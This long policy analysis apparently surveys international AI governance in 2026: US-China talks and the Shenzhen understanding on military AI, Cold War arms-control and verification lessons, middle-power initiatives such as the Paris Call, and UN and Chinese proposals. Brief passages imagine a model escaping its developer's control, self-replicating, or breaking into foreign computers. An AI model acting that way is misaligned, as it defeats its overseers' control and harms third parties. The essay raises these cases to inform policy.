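Supporters of a bilateral deal point to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had argued for years about how to detect secret underground explosions. John F. Kennedy wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected the inspectors would be spies, offered three at most. The three governments avoided the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the text in less than two weeks, and about 100 other states signed within months. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb the following year.

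The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a similar course. Talks stalled while Moscow objected to the American plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, and made progress again after Washington dropped the plan.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required the superpowers' agreement, but smaller states put the subject on the agenda first and later changed the terms. Ireland began proposing a non-proliferation agreement in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution on it without opposition in 1961, years before the superpowers had a common draft. Non-aligned governments later pressed for the article that commits the parties to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, which was missing from the superpowers' identical drafts of 1967.

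The incentives are also different now. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, whereas Washington and Beijing compete to supply other countries with AI. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, but companies build most advanced AI, and several Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, leaving copies that no later agreement could recall. Beijing also has reason to suspect a limit proposed by the country in the lead, since it saw the 1963 test ban treaty as an attempt to stop its own bomb. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan, so talks on AI could also end over disputes that have little to do with AI.

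### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans, led by technology officials from the White House and State Department, raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese, led by the diplomat in charge of relations with North America, complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

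On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Under the Lima statement, an AI system could still sort the radar warnings that reach a president, who might have ten minutes to act on them, and the president would formally remain in control.

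Unofficial meetings have gone into more detail. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials and specialists to discuss AI and national security, and participants have worked on a shared glossary. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Because such meetings do not bind any government, participants can test definitions that diplomats would be wary of putting in writing.

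### An incident channel without defined incidents

Official talks resumed under Trump. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed to a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials therefore have as much reason to be careful about what they disclose as Americans have to attend.

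The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the meetings just before that month's Washington summit to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Including AI in the trade talks gave it regular meetings and senior attention, but it also assigned the subject to officials who don't run armed forces.

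The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control at the Washington summit, while Trump resisted restrictions. Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The two governments nonetheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. Their announcements are nearly identical, as the excerpts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text refers to AI throughout.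 The governments planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces as well, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

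A Cold War agreement was much more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of:

- an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war;
- unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if this could lead to war.

Each also had to give advance notice of test missiles that would fly beyond its territory toward the other. An AI equivalent might cover a model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into computers in the other country. Its drafters would have to decide how quickly a company must tell its own government, since the company would probably know first.

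A channel also has to work in a crisis. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to take their calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both incidents support the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two capitals need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

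### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he called very important. His remarks are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is different.

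| Subject | American accounts | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI in military decisions | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| AI in general | Both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |
| Status | An agreement between the leaders, described on television | Xi's own proposal for more communication and coordination |

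Trump described the "minimum guardrails" for AI to NBC but conceded that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The only joint decision in Xinhua's account was to draw up an action plan for the US-China relationship as a whole.

The Chinese account does not contradict Bessent, and summaries of such meetings often leave things out. But after the Lima meeting, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. If Xi had made a similar commitment on military AI, Beijing would have had little reason to omit it, because it fits what Xi said about human control. Perhaps Xi spoke in general terms and the Americans took this as agreement on military use.

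Even Bessent's version is unclear, because he described the understanding in three ways in one interview:

1. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
2. AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
3. Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first would be stricter than the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons, while the third would change almost nothing. A general could order a thousand drones to find and attack targets on their own and still satisfy the third, because a human would have launched the operation.

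Neither government appears to have published an agreed text. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent expected a session in Shenzhen where the two sides would share methods for testing AI and create the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua did not mention such a session in its report on the summit, nor did Bessent to CNBC. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that it had happened. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders' own conversation may have replaced the session.

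Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected that meeting to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. AI may come up, but neither side has promised a text on it.

### Why inspection makes arms control rare

Even after agreeing on a text, each government would wonder whether the other was keeping to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why this problem is so hard to solve. Rivals seldom agree on the balance of forces, even though doing so would often save them the expense of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals things that would help the other side in a war. If catching cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides want one.

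"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement can also threaten the inspected state's security. It tests this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries. In Iraq, American intelligence used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on the security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed those services, among other targets. Saddam Hussein had broken his obligations many times, but his fear of what inspectors might learn was reasonable.

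The earlier example of the honest state can include this cost. Mutual restraint was worth 3 to that state, an unrestricted race 1, and being secretly cheated −17, so it could accept a treaty if the chance of cheating was below 10 per cent. Now let e be the harm the state suffers from what inspectors learn about its own forces. It suffers this harm whether or not the rival cheats, so the treaty is worth having only if the chance of cheating, q, satisfies

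q < (CC − e − DD) / (CC − CD) = (2 − e) / 20.

Inspection lowers the chance of cheating, but it also lowers the chance that the state can tolerate. Some invented figures show how this can work out:

| What inspectors see | Harm from exposure (e) | Remaining chance of cheating | Highest acceptable chance | Worth signing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a data centre and records of their use | 0.5 | 4% | 7.5% | Yes |
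| A demonstration of a drone | 0.2 | 25% | 9% | No |
| All of the drone's software | 2.5 | 1% | None | No |

In the last row, the treaty fails even if the rival never cheats, because the inspections alone do more harm than the race. The treaty has to be less harmful than the race for both countries, and that condition may be harder to meet for China. It has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies partly on hiding its mobile launchers, so an inspection that reveals how its forces find targets or move might threaten its ability to retaliate.

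### Inspecting a data centre

Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, so an analyst can estimate a site's computing capacity without entering it, much as Cold War analysts counted missile silos.

To check what the chips are doing, inspectors need more access. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to limit that access. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, then rerun small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could confirm the size of the run without taking away a copy of the model.

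A limit on the computing used for training would still face several difficulties. The inspected state would have to declare all its large stocks of chips, or someone would have to trace them from the factory. Rerunning part of the training to check compliance exposes some data and methods, so the two sides would need a computer that both trusted. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit set one year may permit much more dangerous models a few years later. Once a model is trained, an army can run it elsewhere on far fewer machines. The trade-off between verification and secrecy looks manageable for a limit on training, but such a limit would do little to control how models are used.

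### Inspecting the software in a drone

A rule might instead forbid drones from choosing and attacking targets without human approval. Two drones may have the same airframe, camera and processor, and differ only in a setting that requires an operator to press a button before an attack. An inspector could confirm at a test range that a drone requires approval, but its owner could change the setting that evening.

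A thorough inspector would want the program, the trained model and the system that delivers updates, because less access would not prove enough. But a rival could use the same access to work out which vehicles the drone recognises, what camouflage fools it and how it behaves when someone jams its radio. Since thousands of drones may run the same software, one inspection could help the rival defeat the whole fleet.

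Inspecting attack decisions instead of the drones' code might help. Each drone could keep a sealed record of when a named operator approved an attack, and investigators could open the relevant part after a suspicious incident. But a government could cheat by using some drones without the recorder, and few armies would hand over these records during a war.

### Agreements that need little inspection

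Supporters of a bilateral deal can accept all this and still want to begin with Washington and Beijing. Some agreements need hardly any inspection because each side has its own reasons to keep them. No president wants software to start a nuclear war on its own, and a government whose runaway model has damaged computers abroad would usually rather explain what happened than have the damage mistaken for an attack. In Jervis's terms, these cases are closer to a Stag Hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma, so reassurance that the other side will cooperate can be enough.

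Washington and Moscow began similarly, with a direct communications link in 1963. They agreed to limit arms nine years later, when satellites could count the missiles. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing may therefore be a sensible first step, even if it never leads to limits. But such agreements last because they require little of either side, so they are almost no evidence of whether either country would give up a weapon it wanted.

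Chip controls make the next step harder, and the US Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the military understanding. Cold War history gives his claim some support, because Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the arms talks of the 1970s.

With AI, however, an inspector would count the chips. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply. Chips made by an American company leave sales records that help Washington estimate how many China has. The more China relies on its own factories, the less Washington will know, and the more intrusive an inspection would have to be. Export controls may preserve an American lead while making a limit on training harder to verify.

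### A bargain over the allies' heads

American allies have worried about deals between the great powers before. In 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1971 Japan's prime minister learned of Richard Nixon's planned visit to China only minutes before Nixon announced it.

Consulting allies can change what the great powers agree to. In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a deal that would have removed medium-range missiles from Europe but let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia, within reach of Japan. Japan had argued for years that Europe's security should not come at Asia's expense, and the 1987 treaty eliminated the missiles in both regions.

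Taiwan has the most to fear from a similar bargain over AI. It is much smaller than China and hopes that large numbers of cheap drones would help it resist an invasion. Drones that could finish an attack on their own would be especially valuable if China jammed the radio links, so a strict limit on them might hurt Taiwan more than either signatory. China could also ask for political concessions in return for its cooperation. Xi raised both Taiwan and AI in Shenzhen, and Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Earlier presidents said the same, so the remark was not in itself a concession.

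Japan and South Korea could gain from a modest agreement. American bases on their territory would be early targets in a war with China, and a working alert channel would make such a war less likely to start by mistake. In Snyder's terms, a deal between the great powers eases an ally's fear of entrapment and increases its fear of abandonment. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether Washington limits only its own weapons or also those its allies count on.

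Washington could consult several of these governments at the G20, which Japan, South Korea and the largest European economies all attend. But Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut much of the agenda and treated the event as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. That would leave little room for the second half of the plan, in which other countries join what the two leading powers have agreed. The Shenzhen understanding also gives other governments nothing to sign, unlike the 1963 test ban treaty, which they could sign in Washington, London or Moscow.

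## The view that other states should write rules without waiting

Governments that don't want to depend on talks between Washington and Beijing can write their own treaty. Supporters think the two leaders may never agree on anything firmer than the Shenzhen understanding. Other states can establish what counts as acceptable conduct, and a later American or Chinese government can join a treaty that already exists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that great powers will join a treaty written without them. France and China refused it in 1968 and joined in 1992, but both superpowers had backed it from the start.

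### Who wants to go ahead

In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that parties to the CCW negotiate a binding treaty on human control over autonomous weapons. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, spoke of "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and argued that governments had to agree on limits before the weapons spread. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has also raised fairness, telling other leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

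At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a general case for middle powers to act together. He argued that a country negotiating alone with a great power does so from weakness, and that middle powers that are not at the table are "on the menu". On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that none would have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest data centres).

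Japan and South Korea tend to prefer practical standards to a ban, since their forces have to work with American ones. At the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, the South Korean defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, compared military AI to a double-edged sword that makes armed forces more capable but can do harm if misused. Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, argues in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) that sweeping prohibitions are unlikely to win consensus and that American allies should instead build safeguards into the technology they help to supply.

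Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the broadest appeal on 21 September 2026. Stubb's office published their joint statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries backed it, along with the president of the European Commission. They wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation of advanced models before release, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Twelve of the 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, are American treaty allies. Trump rejected international control of AI in his General Assembly speech on 22 September.

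### How two weapons treaties left the consensus forum

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons usually cite the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many smaller explosives, some of which fail to explode at first and later kill civilians.

In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed on new restrictions on landmines but no ban, because any government that wanted to keep its mines could block one. Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of them by asking them to return within 14 months to sign a ban. Austria drafted the text. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part in the final talks in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions,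 including one for mines in Korea, and left when the others refused.

Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions ten years later.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Setback in the CCW | New restrictions but no ban (1996) | No agreement to negotiate a ban (2006) |
| Government that led the way out | Canada | Norway |
| Final talks | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
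| States that signed at the opening ceremony | 122 | 94 |
| Main states outside | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas | The same states, and Brazil |

Britain wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but gave way during the Dublin talks. This shows the process could sway a reluctant government that had chosen to take part. Brazil, which had a cluster munitions industry to protect, never joined.

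The Dublin text also contains two concessions to armies. One clause, which NATO countries wanted because of their alliance with the United States, lets members fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions. Another exempts advanced munitions that contain fewer than ten explosives if, among other conditions, each explosive can detect and engage a single target. The treaty therefore permits some munitions that find their own targets, although campaigners cite it as a model for controlling autonomous weapons.

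### What changed outside the treaties

By the early 2020s the Landmine Monitor, which campaigners publish, counted 41 states that had stopped making anti-personnel mines. Of these, 37 had joined the treaty banning them, and four (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) had not.

American policy moved some way towards the landmine ban. Barack Obama decided in 2014 to give up anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea. Donald Trump dropped that limit in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty had influenced even states that stayed out of it. This is plausible, but the United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so public disgust with the weapon may explain both the treaty and American restraint.

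The cluster munitions treaty seems to have affected the market. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016 and blamed the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. But the United States still had large stocks, and it sent cluster shells to Ukraine starting in 2023.

Neither treaty restrained Russia, which has used both weapons on a vast scale in Ukraine. Five European members near Russia have since left the landmine treaty. A rule that the main producers haven't joined can shrink the trade in a weapon and make it embarrassing to use in peacetime or in a small war. Such rules have had much less effect on governments that believe they are fighting for something vital, which is when autonomous weapons would matter most.

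### Whether autonomous weapons fit the model

Campaigners see the same deadlock in the CCW and the same large majority in favour of a treaty. Most proposals would prohibit only weapons that people can't adequately control or that target people, and would regulate the rest, so campaigners don't need a ban on all military AI. A treaty might also influence the engineers and investors that civilian AI companies depend on. These companies have more to lose from a bad reputation than state arms factories do.

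Sceptics reply that commanders could do without landmines because mines were old and cheap, and armies had other ways to defend a position. In Ukraine, by contrast, both sides want drones that keep working despite jamming. Campaigners may also lack the kind of evidence that turned the public against mines, because surgeons can recognise a landmine injury but nobody can tell from a wound whether a person or a program chose the target.

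Some campaigners answer that governments can act before anyone is injured, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. That ban is good evidence against waiting for victims, but it gives little support for going ahead without the great powers, because the CCW adopted it by consensus, with American support.

The largest difference is in who makes the weapons. Several middle powers, including South Korea, build increasingly autonomous drones, so a treaty would have to overcome their resistance as well as that of Washington, Moscow and Beijing. The two-year mandate that the CCW agreed in November 2026 gives hesitant governments another reason not to leave yet. Pearson asks whether agreements have any effect in practice when the most powerful states openly sideline them. The record of the two treaties suggests that agreements can have an effect, but mostly by changing how their members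 behave, and the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons are among the least likely to join.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron tried a similar approach to civilian AI, with companies among the signatories. About 50 people joined the discussions by video (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting declaration. So did Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

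The declaration was still open to others, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's list, published a day later in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The wording also seems to have changed late, because the text in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian copy does not.

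The signatories made several promises:

- They will develop a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.
- Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents.
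- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said the declaration had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The centre had already argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that companies and governments end up abandoning, evading or ignoring voluntary principles. It wants common red lines and a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

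A comparison with the Nordic appeal supports that criticism. In September the leaders of Norway, Finland, Canada and the Netherlands asked for mandatory testing before release. Seven weeks later, in Paris, they signed a text under which developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The September statement also proposed exploring an international institution, but the Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the appeal, including Germany and Australia, were not among the first signatories in Paris.

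The weaker wording may have been necessary to get the companies to sign. Unlike the landmine treaty, the Paris Call has signatures from some of the main producers, because the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though their own government did not. But nobody can enforce the promises. The strict safety standards the companies pledged to follow are also ones that national authorities set or recognise, and the most important of those authorities for an American company is in Washington.

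### Pooling computing, testing and bargaining weight

Events in June 2026 showed European governments how little control they have over the AI they use. On 2 June Anthropic gave NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and other European organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find weaknesses in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, an order the department lifted on 1 July, according to *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls.

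Hatz is also one of 29 authors of a plan to reduce this dependence. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that mid-sized economies face a choice between relying on American or Chinese models and falling behind. They propose that a group of these countries build advanced models together. The partnership would work roughly as follows:

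1. Members contribute money, computing, data or researchers.
2. A few central sites house the main research teams, while data centres in different countries share the work of training a model.
3. Appointed managers run the project under the members' oversight but don't need every government's consent for each decision.
4. Members have guaranteed access to the finished models, probably under licence, and their companies adapt them for particular uses.

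Countries could save money by sharing a model, because training it costs the same however many of them use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the computers for a leading project will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten countries that split the 2028 bill equally would each pay about $2 billion, before salaries and electricity. Members would also gain bargaining power, since a government with a good model of its own has less to fear if Washington threatens to withhold one.

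The six G7 members other than the United States start far behind it in AI computing. In October 2025, the clusters that the memo's data source had identified were equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the six combined and 1,079,000 for the United States. The memo may also underestimate the costs. It projects that the most expensive training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion, but its notes mention that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

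The paper is more optimistic about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of the 87 already work for American companies and might not want to leave.

The partnership's most serious weakness is that it would still need American chips, as its proponents acknowledge. Washington could delay the project with the same export controls it uses against China. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that nobody has yet shown that the newer methods of training across distant data centres work at the scale of the largest models. The plan might still give members skilled staff and a usable model somewhat behind the leading ones. These would be worth having in a dispute, but they would not make the members independent.

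Pooling tests would be much cheaper. Government institutes already compare methods through an international network, and the Paris signatories want to use it to share results with countries that lack their own laboratories. Shared tests would let Norway or Sierra Leone judge a model without relying on its developer's claims, provided the developer grants access.

Ariga's proposal relies on what allies already supply. She wants them to work through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. Members could require that any military AI system meet common standards for testing, record-keeping and incident reporting before it qualifies for joint projects or shared computing. This would put the safeguards in place before an army buys the system, without requiring a treaty.

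### Whether protected states can keep a separate line

American allies have defied Washington on weapons before. In December 1997, 14 of NATO's 16 members signed the landmine treaty, all except the United States and Turkey. Japan and Australia signed too. South Korea did not, because mines were part of its joint defence with American forces.

By contrast, no country under the American nuclear umbrella has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Austria and Brazil helped to negotiate as leaders of the talks. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and it voted against the text. Allies that have broken with Washington over weapons they could do without have not done so over the nuclear weapons they rely on for protection.

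Military AI probably falls between the two. An ally could renounce certain autonomous weapons and still fight beside American forces that use them, much as the cluster munitions treaty allows its members to fight beside non-members that use cluster munitions. That would protect the alliance but weaken the rule. Shared software makes even this arrangement harder. Ariga warns that allies could end up using AI that has not passed the safeguards they publicly support.

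AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) is more pessimistic about middle powers' freedom. If the United States shares its best systems only with trusted countries, a middle power must choose a patron, make itself too useful to exclude and prove that it can guard the technology. On this account, it is very risky for a government to quarrel publicly over rules with the supplier of its most important software.

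Ariga replies that the dependence is mutual, because the United States needs Dutch chipmaking equipment and Japanese and South Korean expertise. She also cites the dispute of February 2026, when Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to remove safeguards from its models. The government banned the company's products, yet American forces still used its Claude model during strikes on Iran. Ariga takes this as a sign that the Pentagon cannot easily replace its suppliers, though it also suggests that a supplier's objections may not stop the Pentagon from using what it already has.

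The Netherlands perhaps has the most leverage of any middle power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. So far the Dutch government has used that leverage mainly to support American restrictions on China. It has not tried to make American access to the machines depend on rules for military AI. Doing so would be a considerable risk for a country that relies on American forces for its defence.

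## The view that the United Nations should make the rules

Most countries have no company like ASML to bargain with, but each has a vote in the General Assembly. Many of them, along with China, want the UN to lead on AI rules. In the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

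### Why developing countries want a vote

A hospital in Senegal may depend on a model built in California or Hangzhou, but Senegal has no say in how the United States or China regulates the developer. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone".

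Smaller forums have left out most of the world. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. Only the G7 members, the United States and six of its treaty allies, had taken part in all seven. A government in Africa may therefore see little difference between an AI forum and an American alliance.

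Developing countries also want access to AI to be part of any agreement on safety. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of 134 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in a joint statement with China. It asked for technology transfer, voluntary financing, and help for universities and regulators. It accepted the need for human oversight and safeguards against bias, but said countries would need support to put them into practice.

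The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a bargain of this kind. States that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency both inspects them and helps them use it. A similar bargain over AI is harder to arrange because most developing countries have no dangerous models to give up. They can offer minerals, data, markets and help against criminals who misuse AI from their territory, but the United States and China can get much of that through separate deals with individual governments, without accepting limits on themselves.

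### China's programme

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The initiative called for equal rights to develop AI, risk-based testing, and discussions within the UN about creating an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and unilateral barriers to the AI supply chain, an evident reference to the American controls.

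In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a 13-point AI action plan, three days after the White House published its own. The Chinese plan offered developing countries help with data centres, electricity, training and open-source software. It supported the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created the following month. On safety, it proposed assessing risks and sharing information about threats, but no fixed limits on what companies could build.

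Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis written for European standards bodies, lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Japan or any NATO member. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first founding member to ratify the agreement. There were by then 38 founding members, and the organisation was still preparing to start work.

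A council of WAICO's members will take decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Its main tasks will be training, joint research and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. WAICO is legally independent of the UN, which is awkward for China because its government calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. China says WAICO will help the UN by building up poorer countries' abilities. It may well do so, and it may also win customers for Chinese companies. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. The White House similarly hopes that American exports will spread American standards.

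At the UN Dialogue the Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Many developing countries share that aim, but that does not make China their natural spokesman. Two civil society networks complained in a joint statement that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

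### Chinese words and acts on military AI

At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, urged countries to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's conduct matches some of its stated positions better than others.

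| Subject | China's stated position | What China has done |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's role | The UN should be the main channel | Sponsored a 2024 resolution on helping countries build AI skills, which passed with American support; also founded WAICO outside the UN |
| Human control | Weapons should always remain under human control | Endorsed the REAIM text of 2023, but not those of 2024 and 2026 |
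| Arms racing | China will not join an AI arms race | Is building AI into its armed forces, which it calls "military intelligentization" |
| Openness | China will keep its military AI policy transparent | Appears to have published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
| Trade | Countries should not use technology to coerce others | Restricted its own exports of rare-earth minerals in 2025 |

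Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*, said China did not sign at A Coruña because it found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the text would preserve the West's technological lead. Jin also said that China was catching up in military AI and needed room to develop it. This last reason closely resembles Jin's explanation for the American refusal, that Washington did not want rules to slow its technology or restrict its deployments.

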